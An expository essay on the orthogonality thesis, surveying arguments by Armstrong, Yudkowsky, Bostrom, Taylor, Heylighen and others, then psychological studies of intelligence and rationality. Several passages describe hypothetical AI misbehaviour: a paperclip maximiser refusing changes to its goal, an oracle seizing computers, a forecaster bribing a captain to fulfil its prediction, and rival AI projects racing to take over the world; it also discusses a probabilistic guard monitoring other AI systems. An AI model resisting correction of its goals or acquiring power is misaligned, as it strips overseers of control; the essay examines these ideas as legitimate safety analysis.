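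Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent machines, because the process that produces them might be unable to give them some goals. He distinguishes two rival claims. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence we build could have goals in certain large categories. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that every superintelligence we build would end up with one of a small set of goals. He suggests that convergence seems plausible when we describe rational beings arriving at the same morality, but ridiculous when we describe very efficient algorithms all doing the same task. To illustrate the second description, he repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

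Armstrong's main argument against convergence concerns the designers. Suppose a designer wants paperclips, can build a superintelligence and knows that such machines tend to drift towards other goals. The drift would mean fewer paperclips, so the designer will try every available method to prevent it. Convergence requires all such efforts to fail. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness. It also does more to show that designers would want to prevent the drift than that they could.

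He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a decision would lead to. If someone attached an oracle to a human-level machine that wanted paperclips, the machine could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who rejects the thesis must say that oracles are impossible. That position is awkward because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and its defenders would have to say that this ability disappears as soon as someone uses it for a different purpose.

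The weak point is the list of options, because a human-level machine can ask the oracle only about plans it has thought of, and it may never think of the best ones. It could instead ask which plan would produce the most paperclips. The oracle would then have to search for plans as well as judge them, but the question would still be factual.

Armstrong also suggests that a benevolent machine might agree to make paperclips for a day in return for some great good afterwards. Its owners could switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy the next morning. Alternatively, a committee of human-level machines could check everything a superintelligence did, though he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can fool any committee. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

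### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out what to do. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find a plan that would produce many. These are questions of fact, and someone can answer them without valuing paperclips. An agent that simply chose the plan that would produce the most paperclips could therefore reason as well as we could.

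The weak form of his thesis is that some possible agent pursues paperclips for their own sake, since the problem of making them is tractable. In the strong form, the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. An agent that wanted something for its own sake could achieve it at least as well as we could for pay. The only difficulty comes from the task itself. For example, no agent could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, whether it wanted the aliens' money or wanted that result for its own sake.

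The comparison with paid work also explains why a paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism if that was useful, even though it cares only about paperclips. People who were getting rich from paperclips would do the same, and they would still take time to eat. An agent as good as they are at predicting what leads to more paperclips would see the same reasons to learn and to maintain itself, so it need not fall behind more curious minds.

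However, being paid to make paperclips wouldn't change our own final goals. The example shows that we could plan how to make paperclips, but not that a mind could, without special difficulty, keep wanting to make them through years of learning and rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky accepts that such a difficulty would contradict the strong form of the thesis. He replies by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees the murders and is against them now. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

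This gives the agent a reason to protect its goal, but doing so might still take a lot of computation. The Arbital article cites mathematical designs for agents that can rewrite themselves and keep whatever goal their designer chose. As of early 2017, these designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If a proposition of size $n$ took $2^{2^n}$ steps, for example, going from $n = 5$ to $n = 6$ would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky challenges sceptics to explain why researchers should be able to make such designs efficient for benevolent goals but not for paperclips.

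In the comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence. He suggests that a powerful agent might contain many internal processes and might have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its goal. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence could avoid some of that work. Christiano thinks that human values are more likely than paperclips to put an agent at this disadvantage, but that a small disadvantage would matter little. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and chance typically raises or lowers each one's productivity by a factor of two. A project that is 5 per cent less productive than its rival still wins about 48 per cent of the time. A disadvantage of that size would make the strong form false, but most of what people infer from it would still hold.

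The article also tests its arguments on the absurd case of a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. One familiar argument is that the range of possible minds is so enormous that some of them must want paperclips. By the same reasoning, some must believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect such minds to be weak or defective. The size of the range therefore supports only what the article calls an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The argument from payment is stronger, because wanting paperclips will not make a mind miscount them, as false arithmetic will.

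Another commenter asks about powerful agents with circular preferences, like those of the recruit who paid the dean $60 for her own contract. Defenders reply that circular preferences don't count as goals. The commenter points out that the thesis is a tautology if "any goal" turns out to mean any goal that a powerful agent can have. Yudkowsky answers that everything he wants to infer from the thesis still follows if we consider only non-circular preferences. His answer is fair as long as defenders decide what counts as a goal before they look at which goals intelligent agents have.

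### Possible or uncorrelated?

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, meaning that they are like two axes at right angles on a graph, with possible agents as the points. Every combination has a place on the graph, but the points can still cluster along a slope, as they do for people's height and weight. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and a reader who takes it that way will think Bostrom is denying that intelligence and goals are correlated.

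*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defenders of the thesis slide between the two readings, first arguing that a brilliant mind with inhuman goals is possible, which is easy to defend, and then talking as though intelligence were no guide to a mind's goals, or as though hostile machines were likely. The post's small reader poll asked what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 respondents chose no relationship between intelligence and goals or only an extremely weak one. Some may have meant that neither strictly implies the other, and in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. Both samples are tiny, and the wording clearly matters.

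The founding papers leave room for some of this confusion. Armstrong claims at one point that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which might mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely. Bostrom says it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like paperclips than one with human values. That is a claim about likelihood, and if it is true, some goals will be much easier to build into a machine than others.

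One commenter on the post replies that the real thesis only ever concerned possibility, and that it does not alone imply that safe machines will be hard to build. The commenter is right about the texts. Bostrom limits his claim to logical possibility in a footnote, Armstrong limits his to agents that "can exist", and Yudkowsky limits his to the range of possible designs, regardless of what researchers may want to build. The commenter is willing to say that goals and intelligence are unrelated across all possible intelligent programs, but adds that human programmers do not pick at random from among them.

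On this reading, the thesis refutes the claim that an intelligent machine is bound to be good, but has very little bearing on the claim that it probably will be. Another commenter compares it to observing that cars could in principle have any goals, which hardly helps in predicting what cars will be like. Some opponents therefore accept that an intelligent machine could have any goal, and dispute which goals are likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for example, argues that training and competition would be unlikely to leave a brilliant mind with a stupid goal.

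### Capability with no goal of its own

If a goal is a replaceable part, a designer might also leave it out. The perfect predictor that is indifferent to reward was one such mind, and Armstrong's oracle could be another, depending on how it works. An oracle that *wants* to give accurate answers has a final goal, and might pursue it by seizing more computers or making the world easier to predict, while one that just computes answers would have no reason to do either.

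In 2022 a writer using the name janus argued in an influential LessWrong essay that text predictors such as GPT-3 have no goals of their own. Developers train such a model to give a probability for each possible next word in existing documents. To produce new text, they draw a word according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. The model continues a villain's speech as a villain would and a saint's letter as a saint would. Janus called the model a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling stone and a rising balloon without having either motion as a goal. On this account, the characters it simulates may still have goals.

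The account has a sound basis in that first stage of training. The documents already exist, so the model can't make them easier to predict by changing the world, and training rewards only accurate probabilities. But developers then train most widely used models further to favour some responses over others, and the comparison with physics fits those models less well. Even a pure simulator can produce goal-directed behaviour. If its text describes a skilled schemer's next move, and someone connects that text to a bank account, the simulator will move the money as the schemer would.

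In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain data without imitating people or acting on the world. One part would generate theories of how the data came about and give each a probability, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, whether or not the sentence is true, so it could use a lie to learn about the person who told it without learning to lie itself.

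One proposed use is as a guard on other AI systems. Suppose one of those systems is about to take an action, and two theories fit the evidence about its effects. The first has a probability of 70 per cent and implies a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, while the second has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 20 per cent chance. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.067$, or 6.7 per cent. If people had set the limit at 5 per cent, the guard would block the action, even though the more likely theory implies that it is fairly safe. The guard does not need the goal of preventing harm, since people chose both the question and the limit.

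Such a design still has to deal with forecasts that influence what they predict. If a trusted machine announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A machine that learned from the success of its published forecasts might come to favour self-fulfilling ones, and so influence events. Its designers could remove that incentive by scoring it only on events that its answers could not have affected, or by asking it what would happen if nobody read the answer.

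A more basic doubt is whether anything can think efficiently without a goal. No real machine can follow every line of thought. The Arbital article observes that an efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on, and that this choice seems to require some ranking of better and worse.

Suppose someone asks a forecasting machine whether a ferry will sail tomorrow. It currently puts the chance at 50 per cent, an uncertainty of one bit, and has a minute of computing left. If it works out the wind, it expects to end up at either 90 or 10 per cent, which would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty. If it studies the captain's habits instead, it expects to end up at either 60 or 40 per cent, which would remove only 0.03 bits. It should therefore use the minute to work out the wind.

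The machine has ranked two lines of thought without preferring that the ferry sail or stay in port. The ranking comes from a question that a person asked. In living things, it comes from needs, which is why *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". One could say that the machine has the goal of answering accurately. By a measure like MacDermott and colleagues', it might score highly for that goal if the investigator allowed goals about the machine's own answers, but it would score 0 for any goal about the ferry.

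Choosing what to compute is therefore different from wanting the world to be a certain way, but the difference is harder to maintain once the machine can gather its own evidence. Telephoning the captain might remove more uncertainty than any calculation, and bribing him to stay in port would remove nearly all of it. A designer who wants a predictor without goals in the world can let it rank calculations freely, but must either have someone else use the telephone or restrict how the machine uses it.

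## Arguments that intelligence constrains goals

The chess programmer who put a minus sign in front of the scoring rule changed the program's goal and left the rest of the program alone. Critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that anyone could do the same to a very intelligent mind. Some think reasoning can show that a goal is itself bad, so a good enough reasoner would give it up. Others make no claim about good and bad, but think that limited computing power, learning and competition all affect what a capable mind ends up wanting.

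### Hume, Kant and the nation of devils

David Hume held that reason alone never gives anyone a goal. A thirsty man can use reason to discover that the well is dry, but not that his thirst is a mistake. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Immanuel Kant thought that reason also tests what people set out to do. He held that a person acts on a general plan, which must be one she could want everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep fails this test. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan wouldn't work. He needs other people to be honest while he makes an exception of himself, which Kant regarded as a failure of reason as well as of decency.

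In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers what would happen if intelligent machines designed more intelligent ones, which in turn designed still more intelligent ones. If Hume is right, the last machine could have any values, but if Kant is right, a fully rational machine would be fully moral, so an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. That would be good for others, but the machine might judge the values its designers gave it to be irrational and reject them. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He also points out that intelligence and rationality may be separable, and that Kant's concept of rationality may already include morality.

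A paperclip maximiser would pass Kant's test as stated above, because it would want everyone to follow its plan of turning whatever they find into paperclips. Modern Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard have a stronger argument. They argue that an agent that acts for reasons treats its choice of an end as making that end worth pursuing. It must therefore value its capacity to choose ends, and consistency requires it to value the same capacity in others.

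A follower of Hume can reject the first step. The maximiser may value its capacity to choose only as a means to making paperclips, which gives it no reason to respect the same capacity in other agents. A Kantian may still call the machine irrational, but that doesn't imply that it plans badly or makes fewer paperclips. If the Kantian argument works, it makes rationality and morality inseparable by definition. To show that intelligence also requires morality, it needs the further claim that nobody can be highly capable without being rational in Kant's sense. Kant seems not to have believed this, since he wrote in *Perpetual Peace* that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they had understanding.

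### Discovering what is right

Moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing whatever anybody thinks, just as 91 is divisible by 7. Some of them infer that a superintelligent machine would not keep making paperclips. They argue that it would need to know a lot of mathematics to take over the world, and that nobody learns mathematics by observation alone. A mind that can work out such truths should also be able to work out that agony is bad and that paperclips don't matter. If it were fully rational, it would then act on what it had found.

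These realists can appeal to Parfit's man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Most people feel that he is making a mistake he could discover by thinking. The realists can also point out that people have reasoned their way out of disgust that evolution presumably gave them.

One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that mistakes in arithmetic eventually lead a mind to contradict itself or build a bridge that falls down, while ranking paperclips above happiness may never lead to a contradiction and won't make bridges fall. For this reason, some realists accept the orthogonality thesis. They think that reasoning makes a person's outlook more coherent, but that many outlooks are coherent and most of those are false, so the outlook someone reaches depends on the one they started with. On this view, Parfit's man is badly wrong and may also be perfectly intelligent.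 Realists who reject the thesis reply that reasoning also gives insight. They may be right about people, but they still have to explain why every sufficiently capable mind would gain this insight, whatever its starting point.

A machine that knew every moral truth might also fail to act on any of them. The retired teacher knows that she ought to fill in the form for a better savings account but leaves it in the drawer. A machine that cared about nobody could read all of moral philosophy and use it only to predict what people will object to. The realist can reply that the teacher is weak-willed and that a fully rational being would not be. But if full rationality includes being moved by moral truths, the realist has assumed the conclusion, and a machine could be extremely capable without being fully rational in that sense.

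This argument says that no highly intelligent mind could keep a worthless goal, so it challenges the claim that intelligence and goals are separable even in principle. It succeeds only if there are moral truths, enough intelligence always finds them, and nobody can find them and remain unmoved. Bostrom needs only one of these claims to be false. He challenges the last by suggesting that an overriding desire could outweigh any motive that a moral belief supplied.

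### Working out an unfinished goal

Suppose a town council tells a machine to keep the town pleasant. The machine has to decide whether the noise of children makes the town less pleasant, and whether to consider only current residents or also people who would like to move in. No list of instructions covers every case, so the machine has to work out what its final goal is as well as how to achieve it.

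The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in 2017 that a superintelligent machine could be more ethical than Bostrom fears. If it has to learn a complex final goal, it must in effect reason about that goal, looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of all the information it has. Petersen also argues that any planner has to reconcile what it wants now with what it will want later, and that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. When it tries to make its own goals coherent, it might therefore include other people's goals too, and weighing everyone's goals together is a large part of ethics.

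The point about interpretation is convincing. Even "paperclip" needs interpreting, since someone has to decide whether it includes plastic ones or ones too small to hold paper. But a machine can only interpret what it has been given, so two equally capable machines that start with different instructions or training may arrive at different, carefully considered goals.

The claim about agents is weaker. Two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. A machine could recognise that the boundary between itself and others is blurred and still give its own projects a thousand times more weight than theirs. Some goals also leave almost nothing to interpret, such as calculating digits of pi. Petersen himself concludes only that such reasoning *could* be ethical, in machines that have to learn complex goals. His argument is therefore about what that learning process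 would produce, and it doesn't show that a highly intelligent machine with a trivial goal is impossible.

### One word in two premises

In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to how arguments about the danger of AI use the orthogonality thesis. The standard argument combines the thesis with a second premise, that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. Müller and Cannon think the premise about control requires *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which allows them to examine their aims as well as pursue them. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it has the same meaning in both, they argue, at least one premise is false.

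Defenders can answer by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. People would lose control of a machine that could predict, plan and persuade better than they could in nearly every situation. Such a machine would be general because it could handle many kinds of problem, and it wouldn't need to be good at judging final goals.

They can also accept the broader meaning and allow the machine to examine its goal any number of times. It has to judge the goal by some standard, and the obvious one is the goal it already has, just as Gandhi judged the pill by the values he already had. Müller and Cannon could reply that people sometimes reject what they have wanted for years. But people usually do so because of something else they care about, and a paperclip maximiser has no other goal.

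The objection is a good one against anybody who expects a superintelligent machine to be like a more intelligent human being but assumes without argument that it would never reconsider its goals. It does not refute the thesis itself, because Bostrom had already said that he meant something like instrumental rationality. The dispute is over whether intelligence and goals are separable by definition. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a different mistake, the slide from "possible" to "likely", and someone could avoid that mistake while still using "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe, since they accept that people could do very serious damage by designing or using instrumental AI badly.

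### Goals that change with learning

The remaining arguments don't depend on there being a right answer about what to want. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out several of them in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change a mind's goals without making all minds want the same thing.

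One of her reasons is that real minds have far too little computing power to calculate expected utility in a complicated world, and a simple creature can act on impulses that don't form a consistent set of preferences. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to have more consistent preferences, partly because they would otherwise be open to money pumps. If she is right, intelligence and values are not independent, since some kinds of values go more naturally with low intelligence and others with high. But this affects the form of a mind's preferences much more than their content. For example, Grace's creature still wanted balls after it became more consistent by settling on a rate of twelve blue balls for a red one.

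Taylor's argument from concepts does concern the content of goals. In a discussion of her post, she observes that an animal with a brain too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't care about its beauty as mathematicians do. These are examples of limits on what simple minds can want, which Bostrom already allows. Taylor goes further in thinking that learning can also undermine the goals a mind already has.

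Suppose a machine wants as many bells as possible, all over the galaxy, to ring at the same moment. It starts with Newtonian physics, in which "the same moment" means the same thing everywhere. Then it discovers relativity, in which two distant bells that ring together for one observer can ring at different times for another moving past. The machine has to choose whose time to go by, and its original goal doesn't determine which. Taylor compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than the plan shows, and that they connect differently. You have to choose how to stretch the old plan to fit the new one, and she doubts that rationality could settle which way is best.

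A commenter replies that there may be a general method for translating goals from old concepts to new ones, and that researchers' failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Another argues that the weak form of the thesis survives. As long as a goal is coherent and uses concepts that closely match reality, some course of learning should produce an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. The bell machine could also adopt the Earth's time and carry on much as before. Taylor has shown that learning can force a goal to change, but not that the change must be large.

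She also draws on logical induction, a mathematical model of a limited reasoner. The algorithm assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by letting a growing set of small programs bet on them, while a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that they can't be proved or disproved. Their probabilities don't have to reach any particular value, but they keep shifting to fit the probabilities of related statements. Taylor thinks values may behave in the same way, so that reflection would change them without determining where they end up. This is a useful picture of how goals could be neither fixed nor convergent. But it applies only to a mind whose values are open questions for it, and a designer might build one in which they aren't.

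A further argument starts from the fact that choices alone don't reveal where an agent's beliefs stop and its values begin. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a,w) \;=\; \sum_{w} \big[k(w)\,P(w)\big]\,\frac{U(a,w)}{k(w)}$$

where $w$ is a possible state of the world, $P(w)$ is its probability and $U(a,w)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in it. The right-hand side multiplies each state's probability by some positive number $k(w)$ and divides every utility in that state by the same number. The total doesn't change. (Rescaling the new probabilities so that they add up to 1 makes no difference to which action comes out best.)

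For example, a walker thinks there is a one in three chance of rain. Getting soaked would lower her contentment by 6 points, and carrying an umbrella would lower it by 1 point, wet or dry. Without the umbrella she would lose 2 points on average, so she takes it. A second walker thinks the chance of rain is one in two but minds everything that happens in the rain half as much. He would lose 1.5 points on average without the umbrella and 0.75 with it. His average loss from each option is exactly three quarters of hers, so he also takes the umbrella, and the two will agree about any other option too.

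Taylor argues that intelligence probably changes values because it changes beliefs, and beliefs can be redescribed as values. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it does seem to be. An onlooker may not be able to tell from an agent's choices which of its attitudes are beliefs and which are values. But a designer who stores a machine's probabilities in one file and its utilities in another knows which is which, and can change the utilities without touching the probabilities, as Armstrong did with AIXI.

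Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, or almost parallel, though she says it is unclear what question her guess answers. A commenter suspects the angle is more like 60 degrees. In statistics, the correlation between two variables can be expressed as the cosine of the angle between them, so 3 degrees would mean a correlation of 0.999 and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5. The obliqueness view is a claim about statistics and what learning produces, but so far it comes without data, and nobody has a scale for measuring goals or a sample of minds to measure. The view accepts that many combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

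### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that this drift has a direction. It claims that among minds that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals promote intelligence will tend to beat those with narrow goals. If minds converge on anything, the essay argues, it will be the pursuit of greater intelligence. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that superintelligent machines may not be kind to people.

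According to the essay, the paperclip maximiser has burdens that such a rival doesn't. It has to keep its idea of a paperclip clear while its understanding of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal is an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. The essay calls these burdens a tax but doesn't estimate its size.

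Learning where its values came from may give an agent no reason to abandon them. One commenter says he knows his own values are by-products of evolution and cares about them anyway. A machine could likewise learn why it values paperclips and be no more troubled than a man who knows he supports a football team because his father did.

Another commenter objects that even the strong form of the thesis is only about what someone could design, and that some goals are obviously more likely than others to come out of competition. With the second point, the commenter concedes much of the essay's case.

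### What the tax would have to be

Suppose two minds start out equal and one grows 1 per cent faster per period, so that each period multiplies the ratio of their sizes by 1.01. The advantage compounds:

$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7 \qquad\qquad 1.01^{500} \approx 145$$

The faster-growing mind is about 2.7 times as large as the slower one after 100 periods and 145 times as large after 500. A 5 per cent disadvantage hardly affected the chances of winning in Christiano's toy race, where luck decides the outcome once, but a much smaller disadvantage can be overwhelming when it compounds over hundreds of rounds.

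However, a mind that spends 1 per cent of its resources on looking after its goal falls behind more slowly than this. Suppose both minds would grow by 10 per cent per period if they reinvested everything. The mind that looks after its goal reinvests 99 per cent and grows by 9.9 per cent. The ratio of its rival's size to its own is therefore multiplied each period by 1.10/1.099, or about 1.0009. After 100 periods the rival is only about 1.1 times as large, and it would need nearly 1,100 periods to become 2.7 times as large.

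A drain on resources matters even less if it stays the same size while the mind grows. Suppose both minds begin with 100 units of resources and still grow by 10 per cent per period, but the maximiser has to use 1 unit every period to maintain its concept of a paperclip. That unit is a tenth of its growth at first and a negligible part of it later. Its rival never has more than about 11 per cent more resources.

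Translating "paperclip" into the terms of a new physics seems to take a fixed amount of work, perhaps done only once, because the translation doesn't get harder as the number of factories grows. Checking every new copy of the machine for signs of drift seems to take more work as the machine grows. The essay's argument depends on most of the work being of this second kind, but the essay doesn't show that it is.

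A head start also matters. If the maximiser begins ten times as large as a rival that grows 1 per cent faster per period, the rival needs about 231 periods to catch up. That is about ten days if a period is an hour, and more than two centuries if it is a year. During that time the maximiser could buy or destroy its rival. So the tax decides the outcome only if it increases as the mind grows, the rivals start at roughly equal sizes, successors inherit their predecessors' goals, and nobody can end the competition early.

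The essay recognises the problem that one machine could win outright early on and then prevent any further competition. It answers that even a sole ruler would need intelligence to repair itself, watch its descendants and prepare for surprises. In the discussion, the author compares such a ruler to Rome and the British Empire, neither of which escaped the pressure to adapt. These needs give the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do so purely to make paperclips, so the argument doesn't show that its final goal would change.

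Minds that value intelligence for its own sake would also be at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose that an hour of pure mathematics would raise a mind's later output by 1 per cent and an hour of mining would raise it by 3 per cent. A paperclip maximiser would choose mining, but a mind that loves mathematics may choose mathematics, and if it does so often enough it will fall behind. Competition favours the mind that does the amount of thinking that most increases its output, and a mind that values thinking only as a means has no motive to do more or less.

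One commenter points out that ants do very well with little intelligence, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few clever ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Another commenter notes that all thinking uses energy, and imagines swarms of simple self-copying probes spreading through space because cleverer ones would waste energy. If competition ends that way, it selects for copying, and intelligence survives only where it helps with copying.

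The selection argument is about which minds a process produces, and therefore which would be common after it had run for a long time, not about which minds are possible. Unusually, the essay lists results that would count against the argument, including increasingly capable models that keep to their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, and agents with narrow targets that regularly beat agents built to pursue intelligence in complex environments.

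### Values as a filter

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen published in August 2026, argues that a mind without values could hardly think. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, called such a mechanism a vicarious selector, because it does in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. Living things have many such mechanisms, from cell membranes that keep out toxins to a person's sense of fairness. Heylighen thinks they also direct attention, by picking out the few facts that matter from the endless number that don't.

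Heylighen argues that without such a filter, a mind would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. A chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could compare all of these. He concludes that a machine with a single overriding goal and no other values to guide it would be unable to choose among its options, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore unrealistic.

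He is right that capable minds need a filter, but the filter can serve a strange goal as well as a sensible one. The reversed chess program gave away its queen because its filter was made for winning. Training AlphaZero with the results reversed would have given it a filter suited to losing. Similarly, Yudkowsky's people who get rich by making paperclips would use ordinary rules of thumb about steel, wages and transport instead of listing every possible plan, and a machine whose final goal was paperclips could use the same rules.

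Heylighen had suggested in an earlier debate that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environment to develop. Chalmers replied that a machine could have a rich environment too, and that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, designers can build them in.

The argument is strongest for language models, which learn from human writing. They pick up what people think relevant, true and decent together, because the same sentences contain all three. Heylighen says there is zero probability that such a model, asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, would suggest using human bodies as raw material. That is too strong, since human writing also describes murderers and their plans, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those descriptions too. But we can reasonably expect that learning from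 people's writing will usually produce knowledge and ordinary human values together. This gives little reason to expect the same of machines that learn mainly by trial and error.

Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own. An animal's drives come from its need to stay alive, while a language model produces answers for other people and takes its goals from them. He accepts that a system can know how to solve problems without having aims of its own. So although he denies that intelligence and values can be separated, he thinks a highly intelligent system can lack final goals. These claims are compatible if "values" means standards for what is relevant or acceptable in an answer, and "goals" means ends that a system pursues for itself. For example, the forecasting machine that studied the wind before the captain's habits had a standard for what was relevant, but no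 goal about whether the ferry sailed.

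## Studies of people: test scores, brain injury and character

Psychologists have tested many people for intelligence and some of them for rationality as well. Individual cases show that highly intelligent people can reason poorly, and correlations from large samples show how common this is.

### Able people who don't stop to think

In 1993 the psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word *dysrationalia* for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. One of his first examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a club for people with high IQ scores. Of the members surveyed, 44 per cent believed in astrology and 56 per cent in visitors from other planets. Robert Sternberg objected that nobody had conclusively disproved these beliefs, and he feared that psychologists would call people dysrational just for disagreeing with them. Stanovich replied that he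 was criticising how people had reached their beliefs, whatever those beliefs were. That is a sensible standard, but we can learn little about how Mensa members reached their beliefs from a list of what they believe.

Stanovich argues that careful thinking requires both an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold information in memory, follow a chain of steps and ignore distractions. The reflective mind is the set of habits and goals that determine whether someone uses that capacity or settles for the first answer that occurs to them. People who take an IQ test know they should do their best, so their scores mostly reflect capacity. A test of rationality therefore needs questions that look easier than they are.

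Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* discusses the following puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases when they are told they have to, or when "cannot be determined" is not an option. The tendency to do so unprompted is only weakly correlated with intelligence.

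*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) includes another question, taken from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. Frederick found that large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT gave the wrong answer, even though the arithmetic is trivial for them.

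Thinking for longer doesn't always help. Stanovich and West also describe a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95 per cent. But among 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive, while about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. So only about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the virus, or 2 per cent. Someone who has never learned to consider how rare a disease is could think hard for an hour and still get this wrong. Psychologists call such learned rules and procedures *mindware*.

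A person can therefore score low on a test of rationality because they have too little capacity, don't bother to use it, or haven't learned the right method. Only someone who has the capacity and the knowledge but doesn't use them fits the popular picture of a brilliant person who doesn't stop to think.

### How closely the scores agree

A correlation of 1 between two traits means that a person's score on one exactly determines their score on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that neither score helps to predict the other. Values in between are easier to judge by counting the exceptions. If scores on both traits follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the correlation is 0.7, about 5 per cent of the people in the top tenth on one trait are in the bottom half on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, about 16 per cent are. With a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and rationality,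 a city of a million people would have about 16,000 who are in the top tenth for intelligence and the bottom half for rationality.

Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and various tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. But many studies of this kind use university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general public does, and this lowers correlations. Random errors in the tests lower them too:

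$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

A test's reliability is 1 if its scores contain no random error and 0 if they contain nothing else. One reasoning test used by Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, had a reliability of only 0.46, while a well-known test in which people complete visual patterns had 0.81. If the underlying traits correlated at 0.54, scores on these two tests would correlate at only about $0.54 \times \sqrt{0.46 \times 0.81} \approx 0.33$. (As it happens, 0.33 is also the correlation they observed.)

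Burgoyne and colleagues avoided this problem by using latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common, leaving out the random errors of each. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. They combined the results of ten tests of memory, control of attention and reasoning with unfamiliar material into a general intelligence factor.

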